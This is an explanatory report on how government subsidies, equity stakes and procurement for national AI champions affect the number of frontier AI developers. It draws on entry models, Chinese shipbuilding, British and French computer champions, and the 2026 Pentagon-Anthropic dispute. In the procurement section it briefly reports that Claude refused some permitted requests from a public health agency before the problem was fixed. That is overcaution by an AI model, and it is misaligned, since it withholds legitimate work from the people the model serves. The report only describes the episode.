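# Industrial Policy and Public Procurement for National AI Champions: Effects on the Number of Frontier Developers

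## What a national AI champion is and why the number of developers matters

A national AI champion is an AI company that a government favors over its rivals to help it lead at home or compete abroad. The government might give the company a grant, buy a stake in it, provide time on a public supercomputer, approve its permits quickly or award it a large contract. Governments have long done this for makers of steel, cars, ships, aircraft and semiconductors. AI adds a complication because very few organizations can build the most capable systems, so a government that helps one of them may change how many there are.

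Frontier AI developers train general-purpose models (models that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject) at or near the best capability of the day. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are examples. How many developers qualify depends a good deal on what counts as "near". *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 47 organizations developing language models in April 2026, while the OECD, a body of mostly rich economies, finds only eight at the frontier when judging which models perform best for their price.

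"National champion" is a looser term. Stan reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (2026) that in November 2026 the Trump administration was planning to name more than two dozen American companies national champions, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them win business abroad against Chinese competitors. A list that includes both OpenAI and Anthropic favors American developers over foreign ones but does little to favor either company over the other. It may well hurt a smaller American rival left off it.

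Backing champions is a form of industrial policy, which Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define as policy that explicitly targets the structure of economic activity in pursuit of some public goal. Such policy is selective ("We promote X but not Y"), though they note that governments usually leave the second half unspoken. South Korea's government, for example, plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in exchange for shares in a project to build a frontier model, starting in 2027, as Nam reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

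Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by governments, in this case AI models and computing. Salesforce, a business software company, supplies technology to all 15 US Cabinet departments, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its AI agents run partly on its own models and partly on other developers' models, so money a department pays for software can go to a model developer it never dealt with.

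### What the state's tools change

The OECD's *Industrial Policy Handbook* sorts policy tools by the channel through which they work, and ProMarket's *A New Framework for Better Industrial Policies* (2023) separates tools that act on demand from tools that act on supply. Counting developers requires a slightly different sorting, based on what a company needs to reach the frontier: starting capital, inputs that money alone does not quickly buy, and customers.

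Grants and equity investments lower the cost of entry. The Korean plan offers this kind of support but requires participating companies to match the state's money from private sources. This requirement reduces the number of potential entrants because it excludes teams without a wealthy backer.

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for chips, electricity, land and permits. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train models, and that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with less than two years in 2008. A government can speed up approvals, release public land or lend its own computers. For instance, Constantin reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) that the British company Cosine plans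 to train a model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, with BT, HSBC and BAE among its partners. It is hard for a government to stay neutral when it gives this kind of help. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a new port, where somebody has to decide whether to build it near the copper mine or near the steelworks. A power line to a data center requires the same kind of choice.

Money and access overlap in practice. Of Korea's 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips on which developers train most models) and 800 billion is for training data. By Akimitsu's arithmetic, if θ is the share of a product's cost that goes to one input, a 1 percent rise in that input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Chips take 83 percent of the Korean state's budget, so a 10 percent rise in chip prices would add about 8 percent to the total. (The budget leaves out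 the companies' own spending, so the true share is probably lower.) Gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in chips, has a θ close to zero, so its price hardly matters to a chipmaker as long as the metal is available. Both price and access matter for advanced chips, because they make up most of the budget and very few firms can supply them.

Government contracts and help with selling abroad both increase demand for a company's products. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that by July 2026 groups of companies had filed 78 applications to become government-supported exporters of complete AI packages. In November the Commerce Department picked the first 33 consortia. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers, and the packages that buyers choose get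 faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Demand usually helps late in a company's life, because a ministry can hardly buy a model that does not exist yet unless it commits in advance.

Governments usually use several policy tools at once. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, describes the US government as simultaneously reducing the risk of building data centers and power supplies, opening new markets, and acquiring shares in companies along the AI supply chain.

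These policies change a developer's chances of building a frontier model, but they don't bar anyone from trying. A developer without a grant may still find investors, and one without a public contract may sell to banks. By contrast, a legal monopoly or a state's refusal to grant a license forbids entry altogether.

Export controls use the law to deny developers an input. This is much harsher than supplying another developer first, but less severe than outlawing a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American technology.

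Even so, a policy that doesn't prohibit private development can have the same effect as a ban if a government takes it far enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would get priority access to the most advanced chips. Private developers could still train what they could with the rest, but the expected result is a drop "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" at the frontier.

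### Costs that return with every model

State help matters so much in this industry because a developer must pay for chips, electricity, data and researchers before it has any customers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so economists call it a fixed cost. Railways also have high fixed costs, but a railway company can run trains on the same track for decades.

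A frontier model becomes outdated much faster. The OECD finds that a developer stays at the frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper model displaces it. To stay there longer, the developer has to train another model, which may well cost more than the last. Akimitsu cites a 2022 estimate that the computing used for leading models had doubled roughly every six months. The pace may have changed since then, but developers still have to keep paying for new models.

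In a hypothetical case, a model costs $1 billion to train and sells at the top of the market for six months. Its developer must earn about $167 million a month, beyond the cost of running the model, to recover the training cost. A rival with half as many customers must earn twice as much from each one to recover the same amount. If a government gives that rival $500 million, it has to recover only half the training cost of this model, but the full cost of the next. A contract that renews every year, or a permanent share of a public supercomputer, reduces the amount to recover for every model. Small recurring support can therefore keep a company competing longer than a large one-time grant.

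Fixed costs also push a state with limited resources toward backing fewer teams. Ten thousand GPUs might train one competitive model if pooled, but five models short of the frontier if split among five teams. Korea's second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, described this choice between giving GPUs to competing companies and pooling them. Nam reports that, according to Ryu, the companies in the existing national contest told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require pooling. Those companies had an obvious interest in a bigger budget, but the economics support their claim.

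### Fewer developers, or more?

One expectation is that a national champion will crowd out other developers. The favored company gets scarce chips, engineers and customers, and its rivals have to manage with what is left. Investors notice whom the government prefers and stop funding the others, some of which then cannot pay for their next training run. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on AI policy in several countries, contains a blunt version of this view: industrial policy in its present form "functions only to further expand and concentrate private (largely US-based) power". The reasoning is that a few companies already hold the chips, data centers and expertise, so even public money for alternatives tends to flow back to them.

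The opposite expectation is reactive entry, in which one state creates or backs a developer because of what another state or its companies did. Foreign governments fear having to rely on the favored company, so they pay for a developer of their own. This motive is often called sovereign AI, meaning models or computing that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, expects that worries about sovereignty may produce more competitive alternatives, while Washington and Beijing try to protect the market positions of their own champions. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) point to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, and to India's program of about $1.14 billion for computing and home-grown models. Korean officials said that competition had entered a completely different phase since Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos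 model in April 2026.

A government that backs a national champion may end up with one that never comes near the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, and therefore recommends that mid-sized states build frontier models together. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* lists Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have struggled to field competitive products despite heavy public and private spending. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international politics, argues that no state besides the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of the technology. Relying on foreign technology limits sovereignty more than it limits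 entry, since a company can train a very good model on foreign chips, as Korea intends to do. The record of failed attempts is a more serious problem for anyone who expects reactive entry.

The support may also change very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the American program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a rich developer would have trained its next model without a subsidy, the subsidy raises its profits without changing the number of developers.

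### Why the number matters for safety

People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether it is worse to have more frontier developers or fewer. Those who oppose having more argue that developers race each other. If a place at the frontier lasts only months, a company that spends three extra months on testing loses much of its chance to recover its training costs. The more close rivals it has, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the tests, and all of them would have to consent to an agreement to slow down. More developers also means more chances for an accident. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of a grave accident in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 8 percent with four developers and about 15 percent with eight. State backing may intensify the rivalry by adding military motives to commercial ones. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology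 investment could reconfigure…* (Bego, 2026) describes a move in this direction, toward a more securitized and multipolar race.

One argument against having fewer developers is that it concentrates power. A company that alone controls the most capable AI has little to fear from customers, who have nowhere else to go, and a government allied with it would have a tool that no domestic opponent could match. The 2025 proposal to give an allied project first call on advanced chips acknowledges that this "would be a concentration of power". Another argument is that relying on one developer creates a single point of failure. If hospitals, banks and ministries all run on one model, a hidden flaw in it affects them all at once. Research on ordinary supply chains gives this concern some support. In work that Akimitsu cites, natural disasters that struck suppliers caused large losses to their customers,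 especially when the customers could not easily switch to a substitute.

Both cases can be right, because they concern different dangers. They also concern different numbers.

### Three counts that people confuse

"The number of developers" may mean the developers in one country, the developers in the world, or the states that have a developer of their own. These three numbers can move in different directions. In a hypothetical case, country A has four frontier developers, B has three and C has none. A backs one of its four so heavily that two of the others give up. C's government, alarmed, funds a champion that reaches the frontier, and D and E later do the same.

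| | Developers in A | Developers in the world | States with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| A backs one, two others give up | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C's champion reaches the frontier | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| D's and E's champions reach it too | 2 | 8 | 5 |

After C enters, both crowding out and reactive entry have happened. Country A has lost half its companies, a third country now has a developer, and the world total is one lower than before. The total passes its starting point only once D and E have both entered. Fears about domestic power mainly concern the left-hand column, and fears about racing mainly concern the middle one. The right-hand column matters most for any treaty, because governments would have to sign it.

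Actual measurements differ just as widely. Akimitsu finds that frontier models score near 500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index when he groups them by developer, and above 5,000 when he groups them by the developer's country. The index adds up squared market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly.

Korea shows how much the cutoff for a frontier developer adds to the confusion. Three teams remain in its national contest, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, as Lee reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The separate frontier project may then bring the leading companies together in a single new one, which would reduce the number of Korean companies with state support for large models. But Ryu himself says Korea has yet to close its gap with the frontier, so on a strict definition the country has no frontier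 developer today. If the project succeeds, all three counts would rise by one.

It can also be unclear whether a state has a developer "of its own". A joint project of several mid-sized countries would add one developer to the world. Each country might claim that developer as its own, or might find in a crisis that it could not use the model without the others. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. The AI Now Institute notes that Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the British government's AI safety taskforce, once asked whether the United Kingdom should buy the company back. Whether Britain has a frontier developer depends on who would have the final say in a dispute between the British government and Google.

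## How targeted subsidies change which firms enter and leave

A subsidy can raise or lower the number of developers. To see how, suppose several firms sell access to equally good AI models. Each firm's cost of serving one unit of demand is 10 less than the most any customer will pay. Each extra unit that any firm sells lowers the market price by 1. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given (Cournot competition).

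When a firm sells one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit (the price minus the unit cost) but lowers the price by 1 on every unit it already sells. It therefore expands until its margin equals its own sales. If n equal firms sell q units each, the margin is 10 − nq. Setting that equal to q gives q = 10/(n+1), so each firm's operating profit, its margin times its sales, is (10/(n+1))². Each firm would earn 6.25 if there were three firms, 4 if there were four and 2.78 if there were five.

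Each firm also pays a fixed cost of, say, 4 to build each generation of model. With four firms in the market, each exactly breaks even. A fifth would lose 1.22 per generation, so it stays out.

### Cheaper costs for one firm, or a grant for a new one

Suppose the government lowers the unit cost of one of the four firms by 1, perhaps with cheap electricity. This champion's margin is now 1 larger than its rivals', so it sells one unit more than each of them. Each rival sells 9/5 = 1.8 units and earns 1.8² = 3.24, which no longer covers the fixed cost of 4. One rival leaves before the next generation. The two remaining rivals then earn 5.06 each, and the market settles at three firms. Customers end up worse off because the price rises from 2 to 2.25 above the ordinary unit cost, even though one seller's cost has fallen. If the government cuts the champion's cost by more than 2, only one rival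 survives, and if it cuts it by more than 4, none do.

If the government instead gives a fifth firm a grant of 1.22 to enter, each of the five earns 2.78. Whether all five stay depends on whether their fixed costs are sunk, meaning that firms have already spent the money and cannot get it back. If their models will sell for many years, all five stay, because they keep earning 2.78 without paying the fixed cost again. If each firm must pay another 4 for the next generation, which happens within months for frontier models, five firms cannot all cover it. If the grant is also repeated, the supported firm can pay and an unsupported one leaves, so the market returns to four firms, with the newcomer replacing one of the original four. If the government pays only once, any of the five may leave, including the newcomer.

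The government could also cut every firm's unit cost by 2. The gap between top price and cost would widen to 12, and five firms would break even, one more than without the subsidy. This would cost the government 20 per generation, compared with 8 for giving the same cut to a single champion, which would reduce the number of firms by one.

| Policy | Operating profit of an unsupported firm before anyone enters or leaves | Firms once fixed costs recur |
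|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4 |
| One firm's unit cost falls by 1 | 3.24 | 3 |
| A fifth firm gets a grant every generation | 2.78 (with the fifth firm in) | 4 |
| Every firm's unit cost falls by 2 | 5.76 (all firms supported) | 5 |

These results depend on the four firms just breaking even before the subsidy. With a fixed cost of 3, the market would still support four firms, but the champion's rivals would each earn 3.24 before paying that cost, so none would leave.

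### What the model leaves out

AI developers compete largely on quality, and each chooses how much to spend on it. A champion may use public money to train a larger model. If its rivals then have to spend 6.25 per generation to stay comparable, only three firms can break even, although no firm's unit cost has changed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what other developers can charge. If they shrink the gap from 10 to 8, four firms would earn 2.56 each, and only three could cover a fixed cost of 4. The total number of frontier developers may still not fall, because the provider of the free model may itself be one, funded by its other business or by the state.

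Investors may cover a rival's losses for a while if they expect a bigger market later. A rival that earns 3.24 against a cost of 4 needs only 0.76 per generation from them. They may be right, since the market would have room for five firms with equal costs if demand grew until the gap was 12. However, growth can hide crowding out. If the gap is 12 but a champion's unit cost is 1 lower than everyone else's, its rivals in a market of five would earn only 3.36 each, so only four firms can last. The number of developers would then be four both before and after demand grew, and a count would not reveal that a fifth was kept out.

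### Signals to investors and the hope of rescue

Investors can react to a subsidy before the government pays it. Suppose the government announces a subsidy and investors see an even chance that it will cut one firm's unit cost by 1. Each of the other firms can then expect a profit of 3.62 before paying for a new model, the average of 4 without the subsidy and 3.24 with it. That is less than the 4 it would have to spend on the model, so one of these firms may lose its funding because of the announcement alone.

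Being chosen for a subsidy helps the champion raise private money for two reasons. Officials may have examined its technology more closely than an outside fund could, so investors can treat their choice as some evidence of its quality. The choice also makes further public help more likely. Lenders may not be able to tell whether officials chose the company for merit or political favor, but either makes it safer to lend to.

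A government guarantee can also help a whole industry. Juhász and colleagues describe two producers who would each make money only if the other invested too. A guarantee to both can get them to invest, and it costs the government nothing if the investments pay off. A power company and a data center builder could be in this position. The effect on the number of developers depends on whether every developer can use such a guarantee or only a named one.

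Once a government depends on its champion, people start to expect a rescue. International Computers Limited (ICL) was a British maker of mainframes, the large computers that handled government and business records. In February 1981, according to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, a member of Parliament asked a minister to state clearly that he would guarantee ICL's future, although the company had not formally requested help. The next month the government announced a rescue, explaining that some 20 departments, including defense and tax collection, ran vital operations on ICL equipment worth more than £300 million. According to Hansard's *International Computers Ltd*, the government proposed to guarantee up to £200 million of bank loans for up to two years, while ICL's banks continued £70 million of their own lending, which a minister later called an integral part of the guarantee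 facility.

The rescue brought in new managers, who by November were cutting costs and making large numbers of staff redundant. But the government still depended on ICL, which had been the reason for the rescue. Hayhoe's letter *Future of ICL*, to a fellow minister, called the guarantee "a welcome breathing space" and went on to discuss the problems this dependence still caused.

In the entry model, a firm that loses 0.76 per generation stays in business if lenders expect the state to make up the difference. The fourth firm survives, but it takes the place of a better one that might have entered. Juhász and colleagues therefore judge industrial policy by whether a government can "let losers go" rather than by whether it always picks winners. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Tesla, which the support helped to avoid failure, and to Solyndra, a solar company that collapsed. Backing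 one loser is normal in any portfolio, but in Juhász and colleagues' account, the government erred by supporting Solyndra long after it was clear the company would not become viable.

### What happened when China subsidized its firms

It is hard to learn much about the effects of subsidies by simply comparing subsidized and unsubsidized industries. Juhász and colleagues use a short model to show why. A well-meaning government spends most where markets fail worst, but its subsidies repair only part of the failure, so the industries with the most support still grow slowly. A government that rewards its friends produces the same pattern. More recent studies try to isolate the effect of industrial policy, and their findings are more favorable to it. In South Korea's push into heavy industry in the 1970s, for example, the targeted sectors raised their output and productivity, though those results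 do not show how many firms survived.

Shipbuilding provides direct evidence on entry and exit. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) studied Chinese, Japanese and South Korean shipyards between 1998 and 2014, using a much more detailed version of the Cournot model above. There are no reliable records of the Chinese subsidies, so the researchers inferred the amounts from how much Chinese yards' costs of building ships, investing and opening fell after the policy began. They then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

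Between 2006 and 2013, 143 Chinese firms entered and 38 left. Without subsidies, 64 would have entered and 43 would have left, so the policy raised the net gain from 21 firms to 105. China's domestic Herfindahl-Hirschman Index fell from 1,200 in 2004 to below 500 in 2013, equivalent to going from about eight equal-sized firms to more than twenty.

The three kinds of support did not work equally well. Each return in the table is the extra long-run profit Chinese shipbuilders make per 100 yuan of subsidy when the government uses only that kind of support.

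| Support | Examples | Cost, 2006–2013 (billion yuan) | Return per 100 yuan | Share going to firms more efficient than the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, faster licensing | 431 | 32 | 49% |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster tax write-offs | 37 | 74 | 68% |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | 156 | 50 | 82% |

Entry subsidies covered between 51 and 64 percent of the cost of opening a yard in China's main shipbuilding provinces, and they mostly attracted small, high-cost producers. These new yards were idle more often than older ones and invested less often. Combining entry, investment and production subsidies returned only 18 yuan for every 100 spent, because the investment and production subsidies helped keep the weak entrants in business. Even so, by 2020 the number of active Chinese yards had fallen by almost half from its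 2009 peak.

Foreign yards lost customers but mostly stayed open. About 70 percent of the additional Chinese output replaced ships that other countries would have built, and South Korea's share of the world market fell from 48 to 39 percent. The Japanese and Korean firms that closed had accounted for only 1.6 percent of world production. This fits the case of sunk costs, in which a firm that has already built its yard keeps operating even when its profits fall.

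In 2009 China stopped approving new shipyards, and from 2013 it gave priority to a "White List" of about sixty. Barwick and colleagues estimate that supporting only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan per 100 spent, against 37 for supporting all of them. Officials chose only 31 of those 56 and favored state-owned companies. Support with a known end date also did better than permanent support, and did best when it lasted three to five years. The policies with the highest return per yuan therefore kept fewer firms in business. The exact figures depend on inferred subsidies and on a simulation in which yards expect the policies of the day to last, but the difference between 143 entrants and 64 is large enough to remain even if the estimates are considerably off.

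Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, found benefits from spreading support widely among Chinese manufacturers. Their data cover medium and large firms from 1998 to 2007, with more than a million observations of domestic private firms. For each city, industry and year, they measured how evenly the government divided its subsidies, excluding the subsidy of the firm whose productivity they were explaining. A perfectly even division was associated with productivity about 3.9 percentage points higher than a fully concentrated one. The difference was 8.6 to 10.3 points for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 points for cheap loans.

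Subsidies open to all firms may raise productivity by increasing competition. On this account, firms without support tend to make different products to avoid competing, while support open to all of them draws them into the same market, where each has to become more productive to get ahead. A tax holiday for one firm does not have this effect. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, and officials may have spread support most widely in places that were already improving. Leaving each firm's own subsidy out of the measure of how widely support is spread solves only part of that problem.

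The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aghion and colleagues measure firms' productivity rather than their number, while Barwick and colleagues estimate the cost of the weak firms that subsidies attract. Both find that the effect of subsidies depends on which firms receive them. In the manufacturing data, giving more weight to young firms roughly tripled the estimated benefit of evenly spread subsidies, but giving more weight to large firms did not increase it.

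### Two computing champions made by merger

A government can also create a champion by combining its rivals, as Britain did with ICL. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, told Parliament that in 1964–65 three major British-owned computer makers were competing with much larger American companies (Hansard, 1968). Two of them merged in 1967 with the support of a state agency. In 1968 the merged company combined with the third, International Computers and Tabulators, to form ICL. The government took a 10.5 percent stake and promised up to £13.5 million for research over four years, on condition that the company increased its own research spending.

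Benn's main reason was the recurring fixed cost. Research was expensive, products aged quickly and the British companies were duplicating each other's work. In the entry model, two of four firms together earn 8 and spend 8 on fixed costs. If they merge, the merged firm earns 6.25 and spends only 4, so it gains 2.25 per generation. Each remaining competitor also gains 2.25 because it has one fewer rival. But these higher profits allow a new fourth firm to enter, so a merger permanently reduces the number of firms only if something keeps new ones out.

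In Britain three major computer manufacturers became one, although smaller companies did well alongside it. In 1981 a minister described an industry with many hardware and software companies, covering everything from mainframes to microcomputers. It is uncertain how much of the consolidation the government caused. The Computer History Museum's *International Computers and Tabulators, Ltd. (ICT)* attributes the final merger to government pressure, but if Benn was right that the separate companies were too weak to compete, some of them might have disappeared anyway.

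ICL continued to need government support. By June 1976, the government had committed another £40 million to its research and development, and a state agency had bought a further 13.9 percent of its holding company (Hansard, 1976). According to Archives of IT, the telecommunications company STC took over ICL in 1984, after the 1981 rescue, and Fujitsu of Japan bought 80 percent of ICL in 1990. ICL lasted for decades, but Britain ended up without a large computer maker of its own.

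In 1964 the French authorities approved a rescue that brought the American company General Electric into Bull, France's leading computer company. By Bull's account, this left France with almost no computer industry, so in 1966 the state launched the Plan Calcul to build one. Several new companies followed. The most important was the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which gave France a national champion alongside the American-controlled Bull.

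Time reported that after nearly nine years of the Plan Calcul, France approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, which the American company Honeywell had acquired. The merger reduced two manufacturers to one. In 1982 the French government nationalized the combined company, according to Wikipedia's *Groupe Bull*. This gave France its own computer maker again but did not increase the number of computer makers worldwide.

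### How far these cases apply to AI

Barwick and colleagues found that some shipyards stayed open without orders, hoping that demand would recover. An AI developer that pauses for a year falls behind the frontier, so weak entrants should disappear faster in AI than in shipbuilding unless the state keeps paying. Most ships also used mature technology and sold at thin margins, about 6 percent of the price for bulk carriers and less for other types. Where margins are larger, a state has more to gain by shifting profits from foreign firms to domestic ones, which may tempt other states to respond with subsidies.

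AI is also more concentrated than shipbuilding was, so each entry or exit matters more. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for the use of frontier models near 1,150 across a dozen providers, which is equivalent to about nine equal-sized developers. In the period that Barwick and colleagues studied, the index for world shipbuilding was between 230 and 720, equivalent to at least fourteen equal-sized yards.

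The biggest difference may be how large a grant must be to have any effect. China's entry subsidies covered more than half the cost of a new shipyard in the leading provinces. Public AI put the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion in 2025 and gave $30 million, or 1.5 percent of that cost, as an example of what a mid-sized country might spend on a public model. A grant of this size can pay for useful research, but it doesn't add a frontier developer. Spreading money evenly worked well for ordinary Chinese manufacturers, but in AI it can leave every team short of the frontier, which is why the companies in South Korea's contest asked for resources to be pooled.

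The computer makers are a closer match to AI developers because they had to keep paying for new generations of a fast-changing technology. But their customers found it harder to switch suppliers. A government department that had written its programs for one make of mainframe could spend years replacing them, while a department today can probably change the AI model behind its software much sooner. This weakens one argument for rescuing an AI champion, which is that departments depend on its products. A government may still pay for a rescue if it wants a model under its own control.

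Foreign takeovers remain a risk in AI. Public AI cites Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used Finnish and European public supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Such a purchase may give the developer enough money to keep training models, so the number of frontier developers worldwide can hold steady or even rise while the state that paid for the early work loses its champion.

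## How government contracts favor or exclude AI developers

A government contract gives a developer a customer, whereas a subsidy lowers its costs. The contract may bring in little money by a frontier developer's standards, but a company must meet several requirements to win it, and so must any rival that later wants to take over the work.

### How a contract becomes an advantage

A company needs a security clearance before it can do classified work for the US military. Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits described below. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the application. These requirements exclude many small developers, which need a sponsor before they have a government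 customer and must keep paying staff while they wait. They also exclude most foreign developers, because a cleared company must be organized under American law and a foreign owner has to give up much of its control. Foreign developers have better chances at home, as Mistral has had with the French armed forces.

Software that agencies run in the cloud needs a separate security certification. In June 2025, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was certified at the highest levels available for unclassified information. A small developer can avoid some of the certification work by offering its model through a cloud platform that already has the approvals, and Anthropic also supplied the military through partners' platforms. But the small developer then depends on a larger company to carry its model.

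Once contractors build a model into the products they sell to agencies, its developer starts earning revenue and learning what the agencies need. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. With military contracts, however, Anthropic can't see what users type, so it learns only from the feedback the department gives it.

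A developer that has passed military vetting can also cite this to reassure banks and hospitals. Anthropic lost that reputation when the government turned against it in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers then contacted the company with fears and doubts about being associated with it.

By this stage, replacing the supplier takes time. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In September it was still moving the classified work, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Seven months is long compared with the time a model stays at the frontier, though a British department could need years to leave its ICL mainframes. The Pentagon's switch may be quicker partly because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, so the incumbent has to keep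 passing some of the same tests that a newcomer faces.

### What the American contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic's award ran for two years. Each award allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, but actual spending can be far lower.

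If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over two years, each company would receive $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $4 billion when it won the award, so the contract could add at most 2.5 percent. By February 2026 its annualized revenue was about $14 billion, and $100 million was less than 1 percent of that. The sum was also less than 1 percent of revenue for OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion in 2025, and negligible for Google. It mattered much more to xAI, because $100 million would have been a fifth of the company's expected 2025 revenue, which news reports that year put at about $500 million.

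The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), which promotes openness in public purchasing, found that federal agencies committed only $5.6 billion to AI between 2022 and 2024, or less than $2 billion a year for all suppliers and all kinds of AI. It also found that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf licenses instead of custom systems, which favors developers that already have a finished product.

Some government-wide deals bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for them to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for a year. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents. The developers presumably hope that agencies will get used to their products and later pay full price. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* argues that modernizing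 this way leaves government operations "captured by the tech industry". Since four rivals made nearly the same offer, the discounts don't favor any one of them much. They mainly hurt a possible fifth supplier, which would have to give its product away without other revenue to cover its costs.

The Pentagon has since expanded its use of models from several developers. OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks on February 27, 2026, and Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the department's internal AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit show that the department also asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

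### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits on military systems.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered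 that every department contract for AI services include a similar clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

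After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" in the contract talks.

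The department relied on two laws. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached different results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law (section 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
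| First decision | March 26: suspended the designation and both February orders | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Final decision | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Who or what poses the risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

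Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no sign that Anthropic could or would sabotage Claude. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. She concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech. Joel Thayer of the conservative America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

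In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the department can't use old versions forever.

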